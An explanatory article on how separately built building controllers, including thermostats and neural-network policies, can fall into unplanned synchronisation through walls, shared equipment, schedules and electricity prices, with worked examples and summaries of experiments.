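# Unplanned synchronisation between separately built neural-network controllers in smart buildings

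## Building controllers and the meaning of synchronisation

A building controller is a device or program that takes measurements from a building and adjusts the equipment in response, for example by opening a valve or slowing a fan. A large building has dozens of them, often from several manufacturers. Most follow fixed rules, but some now use neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on data. Unplanned synchronisation occurs when controllers that nobody designed to work together settle into a lasting pattern in the timing of their actions. For example, heaters that should come on at different times all come on at once, or a battery and a row of car chargers change power in the same minute night after night.

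Unplanned synchronisation can be harmless or occasionally useful. It becomes a problem when it creates a peak in demand that the electricity supply cannot meet, or when it keeps two machines working against each other. Researchers have studied it mostly in simple devices such as thermostats and household batteries. No published study appears to show separately trained neural networks in one real building synchronising by adapting to each other. Much of the case that they can is therefore inferred from simpler devices and simulations.

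### An office with four controllers

An imaginary office building has four controllers from four suppliers. The first runs the heating in each zone (a room or group of rooms that one controller can serve). The second runs the ventilation, meaning the fans and the dampers that let in outside air. The third decides when a battery in the basement charges and discharges, and the fourth divides power among the car chargers in the garage. All four share one grid connection. The controllers were "separately built", meaning that no supplier had access to the others' designs or training data, although controllers can be more or less separate.

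Each controller uses sensors to measure conditions such as a room's temperature or the carbon dioxide in its air, and actuators to move parts such as valves or dampers. The setpoint is the value the controller is meant to hold. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) gives a representative heating schedule with a setpoint of 21 °C from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and about 15.6 °C at other times.

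The deadband is the range around the setpoint within which a thermostat leaves its equipment as it is. With a setpoint of 21 °C and a deadband one degree wide, a simple thermostat switches its heater on at 20.5 °C and off at 21.5 °C. The room therefore warms and cools in a repeating cycle even in steady weather, and questions of timing arise because of cycles like this. A band that is too narrow causes other problems. *Scalable Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Building Energy System Control* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boston building that chose between heating and cooling partly by outdoor temperature, with only 0.5 °C between the two thresholds. Outdoor sensors are typically accurate to within ±1 °C, so sensor noise alone could switch the system from one mode to the other. On some afternoons in the record, the system alternated between heating and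 cooling.

Equipment that can run at part load usually has a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller instead of a thermostat. A PID controller calculates its correction from the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. PID controllers are still the most widely used kind in industry, according to Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues. The building automation system is a higher-level network over which controllers share readings and receive commands, usually with a central computer where staff can change setpoints. In the imaginary office, the heating and ventilation are on that network, while the battery and the chargers connect only to their suppliers' servers.

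### Forecasters and policies

Neural networks enter such a building in two main ways. In one, the network only predicts, and a separate optimiser chooses the action. Frison and Gölzhäuser (2024), in *Adaptive neural network based control approach for building energy control*, built a clear example for a heat pump. Their network takes in the past 48 hours of data, a weather forecast and a candidate plan for the heat pump, and returns the room temperature over the next four hours. The algorithm tries about ten plans close to the last setting and scores each one:

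cost = Σ Q(y − y_ref)² + Σ R u² + Σ S(u − u_prev)²

Here y is the predicted temperature, y_ref the target, u the heat-pump setting and u_prev the setting one step earlier; Q, R and S are weights. The first term penalises discomfort, the second heat-pump effort and the third abrupt changes in the setting. The algorithm fits a smooth curve through the scores, applies the setting at the curve's lowest point, and starts again at the next step. Engineers call this routine model predictive control, and many versions of it use no neural network.

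In simulations of three houses, the method used 11% to 15% less electricity than a standard rule based on outdoor temperature. A second network did slightly better on the validation data but controlled the houses badly. In one house, electricity use was 22,676 kWh, more than double the 9,853 kWh under the first network. The training data came from houses run by ordinary rules, but the optimiser produced different kinds of data, and Frison and Gölzhäuser suspect the second network was more sensitive to the change. A new controller next door could presumably cause the same problem for a forecaster, since it also changes how the building behaves.

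The other kind of neural-network controller is a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, with no separate optimiser. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a hotel. Every five minutes, the policy receives 21 numbers about a cooling unit, including temperatures, recent valve positions, the time and the weather, and returns a valve opening between 0 and 100%. The reward falls when the room strays from its setpoint, when energy use passes a threshold or when the valve moves abruptly. A fixed safety layer, which is not learned, limits each valve movement to ten percentage points. The hotel also has a forecasting network, but the policy does not yet use its forecasts.

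None of those 21 inputs describes what the neighbouring unit is about to do. That unit can affect the policy only by changing the readings, and most links between separately built controllers have to work this way.

### How many have reached real buildings

Few neural-network controllers have been tested in real buildings so far. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, found 2,892 papers on the two methods for heating and cooling, but only 4% reported a physical trial. Those 104 papers describe 206 trials, 45 of them in laboratories. Of the 206 trials, 23 used reinforcement learning and 183 used model predictive control. Two-thirds of the model predictive control papers used linear equations to model the building, and neural networks were used more often to forecast things like heat from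 sunlight and people than to model the building itself. Neither method has spread widely in industry.

In 148 of the 206 trials, the new controller adjusted setpoints and left the valves and fans to the existing controllers. *Machine Learning for Energy Management in Buildings* (2025), a review of 73 real deployments that also covers batteries and car charging, found the same arrangement dominant. It describes software on an outside computer that updates setpoints every few minutes while the old PID loops keep running. Evidence about thermostats and PID loops therefore remains relevant after a neural network is installed, because the old devices are usually still in the building, taking their setpoints from the new controller.

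Individual trials are consistent with this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two live experiments with the equipment maker Trane Technologies, which saved 13% in a mixed-use commercial building and 9% at a university chiller plant. The learned policy recommended setpoints and handed control back when it had no safe action. The survey treats these as experiments rather than a broad rollout. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) calls the practical use of reinforcement learning in houses "largely undemonstrated". Published reviews will miss commercial products that nobody wrote up, so the true number of installations is probably higher, though it is hard to say by how much.

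Synchronisation needs at least two controllers, and there is even less published evidence on buildings with several. Wang and colleagues found that 33 of 34 recent studies in which several learning controllers shared a building-energy task were done only in simulation. Their own study ran for 42 days in early 2026 on 18 zones of a building in Syracuse, but one team trained all the policies together on one model of the building. The hotel policy now covers 104 units with a single shared network, and the system logs its commands without executing them. An office in which four suppliers' networks each have live control is still hypothetical, judging by the published record.

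### When timing counts as synchronisation

Synchronisation means a lasting timing relation between controllers that chance does not explain. "Chance" must include any patterns that unlinked controllers would produce, even ones that look surprisingly orderly.

Suppose one heater in the office completes a cycle every 48 minutes and another every 50, and both come on at midnight. One cycle later the first is two minutes ahead, then four, and so on. After 1,200 minutes, when the first has completed 25 cycles and the second 24, they come on together again. They will do so every 20 hours for as long as the periods hold, even though nothing links them. For about four hours around each meeting they start within five minutes of each other, so a technician who pulled one afternoon's log could easily conclude that something connects them. A longer log would show that they are not synchronised, because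 the gap between them drifts through every possible value over the full 20 hours and never settles.

Two chillers, the machines that cool a building's water, can be synchronised even if they always alternate, with one starting as the other stops. A search for simultaneous starts would find nothing, but the gap between them stays at half a cycle day after day. This is phase locking, in which repeating cycles keep a fixed offset. The chillers are as firmly synchronised as two machines that start in the same second, because the definition requires a steady offset of any size.

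The cause of a steady offset can still be unclear. The office's logs might show the battery and the car chargers changing power within the same minute. This may have happened only once, because a late meeting ended just as the battery reached its lower limit. The definition excludes such chance coincidences.

If the controllers for a battery and a set of chargers act together every night at ten, the likely reason is that the electricity tariff drops then and both controllers follow it. The tariff is then a common driver, an outside signal that influences several controllers without any of them affecting another. Disconnecting the battery would not change how the chargers behave.

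Coupling is different because one controller's action changes what another observes or the reward it receives. The charger controller might raise its rate whenever the main meter shows spare capacity, and the battery creates spare capacity by discharging. If the battery were disconnected, the chargers' behaviour would change the same evening. Commercial field trials that controlled only part of a building reported average energy savings of 27%, against 13% for whole buildings, and Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that thermal coupling is part of the reason. When a new controller lets its own rooms cool, heat leaks in from neighbouring rooms, and the heaters there may use extra energy that the trials don't count.

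The remaining case is learned coordination, in which the effects of other controllers have shaped the policy itself. If the battery discharges at six every evening for months, a charger policy that keeps learning on site may come to start charging at six without waiting for the discharge, and the battery's policy may shift in response. Disconnecting the battery might then change nothing for days, until further learning alters the charger's policy. This delay would make learned coordination easy to mistake for a common driver.

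The Syracuse trial is a real example of a learned joint pattern, although its policies were not built separately. On the third floor, the policies put extra heat into the central zone, which then warmed the five rooms around it. Nobody had programmed this strategy. Wang and colleagues inferred it from the temperature and load records; they did not switch off one policy to see how the others responded.

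Real buildings will mix these cases. A tariff can start the battery and the chargers together, and a shared supply limit can then couple them for the rest of the night. In the strict sense, coordination is a joint pattern that depends on the controllers' responses to one another. This includes coupling and learned coordination but not a common driver on its own.

### Two measures, and a hundred heaters

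For the electricity supply, the important measure of synchronisation is how far peaks in demand coincide. *CityLearn v2* (Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator of buildings with heat pumps, batteries and car chargers, and warns that devices like these could introduce new peaks. The simulator computes a building's net demand as the sum of its devices' consumption minus any solar generation. The coincidence factor expresses the risk as the peak of the combined load divided by the sum of the individual peaks. It equals 1 when all the devices peak together and 0.5 when two equal chillers take turns.

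The other measure, the order parameter r, looks at the cycles themselves. Treat each controller's position in its cycle as an angle θ, its phase, and draw it as an arrow of length 1 on a clock face. Average the arrows of all N controllers, and r is the length of the result:

r = |(1/N) Σ exp(iθ_j)|

If every arrow points the same way, r is 1; if they spread evenly around the dial, r is 0. The value of r is a good measure of whether machines are in step, but a poor measure of synchronisation in general. For the alternating chillers, r is always 0, although they are perfectly locked. For the two unlinked heaters, it swings between 1 and 0 over their 20 hours and averages about 0.64. With only two machines, it is more reliable to draw one arrow for the difference between their phases and average that arrow over a long time. The average arrow has length 1 for the chillers and 0 for the heaters.

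Angles of this kind also belong to the standard theory of how coupled cycles lock, the Kuramoto model, which Mehta and Meyn (2025), in *Functional role of synchronization*, survey. Each oscillator has a natural speed ω_i, feels some random noise, and drifts towards the others with a strength κ:

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + (κ/N) Σ sin(θ_j − θ_i) + noise

The oscillators run at close to their own speeds until κ passes a critical value, above which they share a common speed. This value is low for the two heaters because, without noise, they lock as soon as the pull can lengthen the 48-minute cycle and shorten the 50-minute one by about a minute each. A thermostat is not a smooth oscillator, so the figure is only a guide, but it suggests that a weak link could be enough to synchronise machines that are nearly alike. Mehta and Meyn treat a domestic water heater with on and off thresholds as an oscillator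 of this sort. They name synchronisation of a whole population of such loads, with massive surges in power, as the worst emergent behaviour.

Suppose a building has 100 electric heaters of 5 kW, each on for 30% of the time. If they run independently, the average load is 100 × 5 × 0.3 = 150 kW, with a standard deviation of 5 × √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 23 kW. The load reaches 220 kW about 0.2% of the time. If all the heaters run in step, the average load is still 150 kW and the energy bill, at a flat price, is the same, but the load surges to 500 kW for 30% of the time and is zero for the rest. A supply with a limit of 250 kW could comfortably serve the independent heaters, but the synchronised heaters would draw twice that limit whenever they were on.

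| System | Phase locked? | Order parameter r | Coincidence factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heaters, 48 and 50 minutes | No | Swings from 0 to 1, average 0.64 | 1 over 20 hours |
| Two equal chillers taking turns | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100 independent heaters | No | About 0.09 on average | About 0.44, taking 220 kW as the peak |
| 100 heaters in step | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 100 heaters in even rotation | Yes | 0 | 0.3 |

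The last row is the best outcome for the supply, a flat 150 kW, and it takes as much synchronisation as the worst one.

Even partial synchronisation can make the total load much more variable. If every pair among N heaters has a correlation ρ between their on and off states, the variance of the total load is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if the heaters were independent. With 100 heaters and a correlation of only 0.1, that factor is 10.9, and the standard deviation rises from 23 kW to about 76 kW. A correlation this weak would be hard to notice by comparing two of the heaters.

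## Physical links between controllers: air, walls, equipment and people

Two controllers can affect each other without exchanging data, because one controller's actions can change another's readings. This happens when heat leaks through a wall, refrigerators share a compressor, or lifts serve the same queues of passengers. Physical links like these are the simplest form of coupling in a building. Researchers have studied them mostly in devices that don't learn. The mechanism is easier to follow in such devices, but it is unclear how much of it applies to neural networks.

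### The thermostat cycle

A heated zone with a thermostat obeys a short heat balance:

C dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + sP

Here T is the zone's temperature and T_out is the outdoor temperature. C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the zone by one degree. R is the thermal resistance, the temperature difference that drives one kilowatt out of the zone. P is the heater's power, and s is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The thermostat switches s only at the edges of the deadband.

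Take C = 2 kWh/°C, R = 4 °C/kW, P = 10 kW, 0 °C outdoors and a deadband from 20 to 21 °C. In the middle of the band the zone loses about 5.1 kW. With the heater on, 4.9 kW remains to warm the zone, which climbs one degree in about 25 minutes. With the heater off, the loss cools it by one degree in about 23 minutes. The exact times come from solving the equation:

t_on = RC ln((40 − 20)/(40 − 21)) = 24.6 minutes

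t_off = RC ln(21/20) = 23.4 minutes

The 40 in the first line is the temperature the zone would eventually reach if the heater never stopped. The whole cycle lasts 48 minutes, the same as the faster heater's in the earlier example, but it changes with the weather. At 10 °C outdoors, the heater runs for 16 minutes and is off for 46, so the cycle lengthens to 62 minutes.

### A neighbour behind the wall

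Put a second zone next door and the equation for the first gains one term:

C dT₁/dt = (T_out − T₁)/R + s₁P + (T₂ − T₁)/R_w

R_w is the thermal resistance between the zones. The second zone follows the same equation with the subscripts swapped, and the new term is the only link between the two zones.

Suppose the zones are identical and 0.5 kW flows between them for each degree of difference (R_w = 2 °C/kW). This is a large flow, more like that through a wide opening than a closed wall. The first zone is five minutes ahead, so while both heaters are on it is about 0.2 °C warmer and loses about 100 W to the second. This slows the first zone's warming a little and speeds up the second's, so the first reaches 21 °C about 4.3 minutes before the second.

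The heat flow reverses as the zones cool. The first zone began cooling earlier and is now colder, so heat from its neighbour slows its cooling and speeds up the neighbour's. The two zones reach 20 °C about 3.6 minutes apart. After four full cycles the gap is about 1.2 minutes, and it keeps shrinking. Each thermostat only compares its own temperature with two limits and has no information about the other.

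Real zones differ, so their natural cycles differ too. Give the second zone 4% more heat capacity and its cycle lasts 50 minutes. It now tends to fall behind by two minutes per cycle while the exchange of heat pulls it back. Let ψ be the first zone's lead as a fraction of a cycle, between 0 and ½, and let f₁ and f₂ be the natural speeds in cycles per hour. If the link is weak, the wall stores no heat and the on and off times are about equal, then averaging over a cycle gives:

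dψ/dt = (f₁ − f₂) − (1/(R_w C)) · 2ψ(1 − 2ψ)

The pull is greatest when one zone leads by a quarter of a cycle, where 2ψ(1 − 2ψ) equals ¼. The zones therefore lock only if 1/(R_w C) is at least four times the difference in their speeds. For cycles of 48 and 50 minutes, the link must carry at least 0.4 kW per degree. At 0.5 kW per degree the zones lock, but the slower one stays about seven minutes behind.

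An ordinary partition carries far less heat. Sen, Amegashie and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of Air and Wall Temperatures in Multiroom Buildings*, estimated that 5 W per square metre per degree passes between the air of a room and a 9 m² wall. Through both faces of the wall, that makes about 23 W per degree from one room to the next. At that rate, the two zones would synchronise only if the periods of their natural cycles differed by no more than six or seven seconds, so a closed wall alone is unlikely to synchronise two rooms unless they are almost identical.

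### The Kuramoto threshold and where thermostats depart from it

The Kuramoto model has the same structure, with a sine in place of the parabola. Two of its oscillators lock when the coupling strength κ exceeds the difference between their natural speeds. With many differing oscillators, the order parameter stays near zero until κ reaches the critical strength κ_c. Above it, the oscillators with speeds near the middle of the range lock first, and others join them as κ rises. For a very large population without noise, in which natural speeds cluster symmetrically around one peak, the threshold is:

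κ_c = 2/(π g(ω₀))

where g(ω₀) is the density of natural speeds at the peak. Machines that are nearly alike have a tall, narrow peak and so a low threshold. A building full of identical units from one manufacturer needs a weaker link than a building with a mixture.

Tiny electronic devices show how mismatch limits synchronisation. *Thermal coupling and effect of subharmonic synchronization* (2020) describes two switching oscillators on a chip, linked only by the heat they give off. The experimenters changed the frequency of one by changing its supply current. With the devices 21 micrometres apart, they were locked at 740 microamperes but began to behave as if uncoupled from 760 microamperes. The paper also reports a wider variety of synchronised behaviour at 12 micrometres, where the heat link was stronger. Devices this small settle almost at once, so the results support the principle but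 don't indicate what the values would be for a room.

In the Kuramoto model, every oscillator pulls equally on every other, and the pull acts on their phases continuously and without delay. A thermostat, by contrast, switches only when its own temperature reaches a limit, so heat from a neighbouring room affects it by gradually changing when it switches. A compressor that must rest before restarting may be unable to respond for a few minutes. A room also exchanges heat directly with only the rooms around it, and the effect is delayed because walls take time to warm.

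In concrete, a temperature wave with a 48-minute period shrinks by roughly 63% every 2.5 cm and arrives later the deeper it goes. After 10 cm, only about 2% of it remains, and it is more than half a cycle late. In a simple phase model, a lag of between a quarter and three-quarters of a cycle makes the zones drift towards taking turns instead of running in step. A heavy wall could therefore favour alternation, but so weakly that a person opening a door might easily outweigh the effect.

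### Experiments with rooms and cavities

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Synchronization of natural convection in thermostatically-controlled adjacent cavities*, Chavez-Martinez, Sanchez-Lopez and colleagues placed two box-shaped cavities on either side of a common wall and gave each its own computer-based thermostat. The cavities synchronised, sometimes in phase and sometimes out of phase. The phase difference fluctuated around zero when the cavities were less than 2 °C warmer than the laboratory, and grew as that temperature difference increased.

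In a follow-up, Chavez-Martinez and colleagues tested shared walls of different thickness and material while keeping the inside dimensions the same. The frequency of the temperature cycle hardly changed, but the phase difference between the cavities did. Changing the wall's thermal resistance could even reverse which cavity led. These experiments are the most direct evidence that separate thermostats can synchronise through a wall. They also suggest that an engineer cannot predict the phase difference from the thermostats alone, because it also depends on the wall.

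Interaction between heaters is harder to show in occupied rooms than in cavities. Sen and colleagues recorded the temperatures on a dormitory floor of 50 rooms every five minutes for three days in March 2010. Temperatures in two neighbouring rooms were strongly negatively correlated at the same moment, but positively correlated at delays of 1 and 1.5 days. It is unclear from these data whether the heaters affected each other. The record also contained a daily rhythm and perhaps the effect of lower heating at night, the students were using the rooms throughout, and correlations at delays of a day or more mean little in a three-day record.

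The same researchers modelled a line of rooms with heat-storing walls, whose behaviour depends on two ratios. K is the heat flow per degree between room air and wall, relative to that from the room to the outside, and they estimated it at 0.188 for a typical room. The other ratio, m, is the wall's heat capacity divided by the air's, which they estimated at 142. In a companion model of rooms in a ring, Sen (2012) likewise put the energy in the walls at more than 100 times that in the air.

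If m is zero, each wall takes a temperature between those of its two rooms and passes heat straight across. As m becomes very large, the wall's temperature stops changing, and each room behaves as if it were alone. The estimate of 142 is towards the large end, but Sen and colleagues set m to 1 in their simulation, which makes the walls far lighter than they had estimated. The wall temperatures then oscillated slightly at the same frequency as the rooms, and the researchers suggested that this could synchronise the rooms in the long term. However, every simulated room began at the same temperature with its heater on, so the runs did not test whether rooms that start in different states would synchronise. The researchers concluded that the model needed more physical effects before anyone could reasonably compare it with the dormitory.

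### Shared compressors and shared passengers

Shared equipment can link controllers more strongly than a wall does. In a supermarket, many display cases use the same compressors. When a case becomes too warm, its controller opens a valve that lets in refrigerant. The refrigerant evaporates and flows into a suction line that all the cases share. The pressure in that line affects how fast each case with an open valve cools, so opening one valve changes when the others open and close.

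*Stochastic Analysis of Synchronization in a Supermarket Refrigeration System* (Leth, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2015) reports that similar display cases tend to synchronise in practice. Their valves open and close at the same time, which wears out compressors. The paper itself simulates two identical cases, each of which opens its valve at 5 °C and closes it at 0 °C. Without noise, the model has a stable cycle in which both valves move together, but only pairs that start close enough to that cycle settle into it.

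Leth and colleagues then made each valve switch at a random point near its limit, as it would with a noisy sensor. With a margin of ±0.01 °C, pairs that started close enough still synchronised quickly and mostly stayed synchronised. With ±0.1 °C, they were synchronised only occasionally. A tenth of a degree is a small error in a five-degree band, so synchronisation looks fragile in the model, even though it is said to be common in real shops. Without logs from a shop, we can only guess at the reason. The link in a real shop may be stronger than the one in the model, or real sensors may vary less from one moment to the next. A sensor that always reads half a degree high, for example, shifts the limit but adds no randomness.

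Lifts affect each other through the people waiting for them. In *Synchronization effects in the dynamical behavior of elevators*, Pöschel and Gallas (1994) simulated ten lifts in a 50-floor building when everyone wants to go home. Passengers appear at random on each floor, at an average rate of μ per time step, and all travel to the ground floor. A lift holds 20 people, moves one floor per step and waits five steps at each stop.

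At μ = 0.01 the lifts reached the ground floor independently. At about 0.03 they began to arrive in regular bursts, roughly when ten lifts could no longer keep up with the queues. The cause is probably the same as in bus bunching. A lift that stops at every floor clears the queues for the lift behind it, which then completes its trip faster and catches up. Demand acts like coupling strength in the Kuramoto model, so the same lifts can switch between independent and synchronised movement as demand changes during the day.

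In those runs, full lifts stopped for passengers they had no room for. When Pöschel and Gallas let full lifts go straight down, synchronisation occurred only over a very small range of demand. The building and the passengers were the same, so a modest change to the controllers' rules removed most of the synchronisation.

### One air handler, many zones

Many large buildings cool their zones from a central air handler, which chills air and blows it through ducts. A damper at each zone controls how much air the zone receives. *Statistical mechanics of thermostatically controlled multizone buildings* (Fuentes Valenzuela, Williams and Chertkov, 2023) models identical zones whose dampers have two positions, 20% and 100% of full flow. Each damper opens fully when its zone is warmer than the setpoint and closes to 20% when it is cooler, with no deadband.

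In this model, the zones do not affect each other if the air handler holds its supply air at a constant temperature. A warm zone takes more air, and the air handler uses more power. If the air handler holds its power constant instead, opening a damper spreads the same cooling over more air. The supply air becomes warmer, so other zones warm up and open their dampers as well.

This example uses three values from their model: an outdoor temperature of 30 °C, a setpoint of 25 °C and a full flow of 1 kg of air per second for each zone. It has five zones and 20 kW of cooling.

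| Dampers | Total airflow | Supply air | Resulting zone temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 20% | 1 kg/s | 10 °C | 24.3 °C, so they stay at 20% |
| All fully open | 5 kg/s | 26 °C | 27.3 °C, so they stay open |
| One open, four at 20% | 1.8 kg/s | 18.9 °C | Open zone heads for 22.6 °C, the others for 26.8 °C |

A mix of open and closed dampers cannot last, because a zone with an open damper becomes cold enough to close it while the others become warm enough to open theirs. The building therefore has two stable states at the same cooling power, one comfortable and one too warm. The warm state is wasteful because the modelled building takes in only outdoor air, and the large airflow carries much of the cooling outside.

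Small random disturbances, such as people coming and going, occasionally switch all the zones from one state to the other together. In an earlier version of the work, Fuentes Valenzuela, Williams and Chertkov (2022) found that these joint switches became rarer as they added zones. Under large disturbances, the two states disappeared and each zone's temperature fluctuated around its setpoint. The zones do not follow a regular cycle, so they are coordinated but not phase-locked. The researchers had not yet compared the model with measurements from a building, and they expected differences between zones to matter. An air handler that keeps its supply temperature constant would avoid the effect.

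### Twenty units that did not lock

The best evidence against synchronisation through physical links comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Tunable Experimental Testbed for Evaluating Load Coordination Methods* (Geller and Mathieu, 2023) describes 20 model houses built in a warehouse and placed close together on two levels of pallet racks. Each was a foam cube about 1.2 metres on a side, with a small window air conditioner, a software thermostat, and a water tank to imitate the heat stored in walls and furniture. Geller and Mathieu found no phase locking between neighbours and no tendency for them to switch at the same moment.

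They also sent regular on and off requests to all 20 units and again saw no strong synchronisation. When they forced most of the units into the same state and then released them, the units quickly drifted apart. A physical link strong enough to matter would have slowed or stopped that drift.

The construction of the boxes explains much of the result. The foam let through about 5 W of heat for each degree of temperature difference between a box and the warehouse. Even if two boxes stood face to face, only about 0.4 W per degree would pass between them, whereas each air conditioner typically removed about 375 W of heat from its box. Warm exhaust from a neighbour was a more plausible link, since an air conditioner's power rose by 1.36% for each degree of warming around it. In a large warehouse, though, the exhaust would mix with a lot of other air.

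The units also differed more than their shared design would suggest. They had two sizes of water tank, and some stood near a cold wall or caught the sun. The position of the temperature sensor made the largest difference. Cycle lengths varied widely under identical settings, and Geller and Mathieu left most of that variation in place because they wanted a realistic mixture. They noted that more closely matched units could have stayed together after starting together. That would not have been synchronisation as defined here, because units with equal cycle lengths stay together without any link.

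The positive and negative results therefore fit one explanation, that synchronisation depends on the strength of the physical link and how much the controllers' natural cycles differ. The cavities shared a wall, and supermarket cases share a pressure line that acts on every open valve, while the Los Alamos boxes had almost no link and widely different cycles. Noise probably matters as well, judging by the simulated display cases. This explanation is inferred from separate experiments, none of which measured link strength, the spread of natural cycles and noise together in a full-size building, as a proper test would need to do.

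### What carries over to a neural policy

This coupling can affect any controller. Heat from next door changes a policy's temperature reading just as it changes a thermostat's, and if the network was trained without that neighbour, nothing in its training ensures that it responds correctly. Phase locking also requires each controller to have a rhythm of its own. A thermostat gets this rhythm from its deadband. The hotel policy described earlier can set its valve anywhere between 0 and 100%, so in steady weather it could in principle settle at one opening. A cycling thermostat next door would then push that opening up and down at the thermostat's frequency. The two would keep a fixed timing relation, but the policy's movement would stop soon after the thermostat's did.

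A controller with smooth output can still oscillate. If it reacts strongly to old information, it corrects too late, overshoots and corrects again. If the sensor in the zone from the worked cycle responds 15 minutes after the heater's output changes, a simple smooth controller starts to oscillate by itself once its response exceeds about 12.6 kW per degree. It then completes a cycle in about an hour. At that threshold, a 10 kW heater goes from off to full power over 0.8 °C. A neural policy with a response that steep would cycle with much the same rhythm as a thermostat and could lock to a neighbour in the same way.

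With the air handler, the joint jump between states also depends on steepness. The zones must respond sharply to temperature, but their dampers don't need to switch on and off. In the five-zone example, both stable states remain if the two-position dampers are replaced with smooth ones that open from 20% to 100% between 25 and 26 °C. If the same movement is spread from 24 to 28.5 °C, only one stable state remains, with every damper about two-thirds open.

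Some actions are discrete regardless of which controller chooses them. A lift either stops at a floor or passes it, so a neural dispatcher would still face the queues that make lifts bunch, although a better rule might avoid most of the bunching. In most field trials of heating and cooling, the network only adjusts setpoints, and thermostats may still switch the equipment on and off. When the network raises a setpoint, it changes when a heater switches, and the heat still reaches the room next door.

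## Synchronisation through a shared price or timetable

Controllers that follow the same schedule or tariff can synchronise even when no heat, air or refrigerant passes between them. They do not coordinate, but the street's supply cable carries the same surge as it would if they did.

The evidence for synchronisation through a shared price or timetable is much better than for synchronisation through physical links, and includes measurements from hundreds of homes. A serious objection is that a price may change once millions of devices respond to it.

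### A common start at seven

Take the heated zone from the earlier example, with a 10 kW heater and 0 °C outdoors, and give it the schedule of 21 °C by day and 15.6 °C by night. At 7 a.m. the heater comes on and has to warm the zone by 5.4 degrees. With RC equal to 8 hours, this takes:

t = RC ln((40 − 15.6)/(40 − 21)) = 2.0 hours

A hundred such zones would draw 1,000 kW continuously for two hours. When their thermostats began to cycle at nine, the zones would still be roughly in step. Zones with slightly different cycles take hours to drift apart. Later in the day, with their cycles spread out, they would draw about 510 kW on average, but the next morning's start would bring them back into step.

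Homes end up with the same thermostat schedule if nobody changes the manufacturer's default. Lee and Zhang, of Cornell University, examined thermostat data from homes in New York and linked default schedules to a morning peak about 40% higher. Thermostats in separate homes don't receive each other's readings, and the peak can be explained without any coupling between them, although cold mornings and working hours also affect all the homes at once.

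### Why the fluctuations stop averaging out

When devices switch independently, one device's rise in demand often coincides with another's fall. A group's average total load therefore grows in proportion to its size N, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √N. Engineers rely on this when they size cables and transformers. When the devices respond to the same price, the √N growth applies only to the variation in demand that the price does not cause.

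Let m(p) be a device's average load at price p, and v(p) the variance of its load around that average. If the devices are alike and switch independently at any given price, the variance of their total load is:

Var(total) = N · E[v(p)] + N² · Var[m(p)]

where E stands for the average over prices. The part with N is the ordinary randomness that averages out. The part with N² arises because the price moves every device at once, and as a share of the average load it does not shrink however large the group becomes.

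Suppose the 5 kW heaters, each on for 30% of the time overall, respond to a price that is high in half of all hours and low in the other half. Each heater has a 20% chance of being on when the price is high and a 40% chance when it is low. For 100 heaters, this raises the standard deviation of the total load from 23 kW to about 55 kW, or 37% of the average load. For 10,000 heaters, the standard deviation is still 33% of the average, compared with 1.5% if they ran independently.

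### Batteries that buy below a threshold

Han, Witthaut and colleagues (2022), in *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response*, simulated this effect with household batteries. Each household uses 0.5 kW on average, with random variation of its own, and every household sees the same hourly price. The price wanders randomly around a mean, with a mean and spread taken from the German intraday market. A household's controller compares the price with the highest price it will accept:

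p_a = k + (q − k)S

S is the battery's charge, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). The acceptable price is k when the battery is empty and q when it is full, with k higher than q. Below the acceptable price, the household meets its demand from the grid and charges the battery at a fixed maximum rate. Above it, the household draws on the battery until it is empty.

One of their sample households has a 10 kWh battery that charges at 2 kW, with k at 40 cents and q at 20. If 100 such households have empty batteries after a long period of high prices, they draw about 50 kW together. When the price then drops to 30 cents, which is below the mean of about 39 but not unusually low, every controller accepts it and the load jumps to 250 kW. After three hours each battery is 60% full, the acceptable price has fallen to 28 cents, and all the controllers stop charging. If the batteries had been full when the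 price dropped, no household would have bought any power.

Demand can therefore peak when electricity is only moderately cheap. Han and colleagues point out that this peak may come just when generation is short, the opposite of what flexible pricing is meant to achieve. The batteries synchronise mainly because the expensive period empties them all, which removes the differences between them.

Without batteries, the simulated total stayed close to its average and never reached twice that level. With them, it was usually either zero or at full charging power, and rarely in between. Extreme peaks became possible once battery capacity passed a threshold, and increasing capacity further made them rarer but bigger. Prices that changed slowly reduced the peaks, but only because the batteries could not last through the expensive periods, and the households paid more.

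The controller worked well for a single household. Han and colleagues had chosen k and q to minimise the average cost of electricity, and a 40 kWh battery cut that cost by more than a factor of four. A household would not have seen any problem in its own bill.

Several assumptions favour synchronisation. All the batteries are the same size, all the controllers have the same k and q, charging is all or nothing, and no controller makes forecasts. Most importantly, buying does not affect the price. Real households would differ more, but the variance formula suggests that they would have to differ a great deal to avoid synchronising, because even a modest shared response dominates the total in a large group. A learned policy that receives the same price could respond in much the same way.

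### Purchases that can wait

*Econophysics of adaptive power markets* (Krause, Börries and Bornholdt, 2013) presents a simpler model that produces more dramatic peaks. It represents uses such as washing or heating, which people need only occasionally and can postpone. Each of a million consumers has a highest acceptable price, always below the average market price of 1. When the market price falls to that level, the consumer uses one unit of electricity. The model then redraws the acceptable price somewhere between zero and its old value, which makes the consumer less willing to buy again. In each time step without a purchase, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the acceptable price rises, reflecting a growing need.

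On average, 979 of the million consumers bought electricity in each step. At the peaks, demand was more than a hundred times higher. Prices fell below half the average in only 0.14% of steps, but 16% of all consumption took place in those steps. This saved the consumers money, as they paid 0.65 on average for electricity with an average price of 1.

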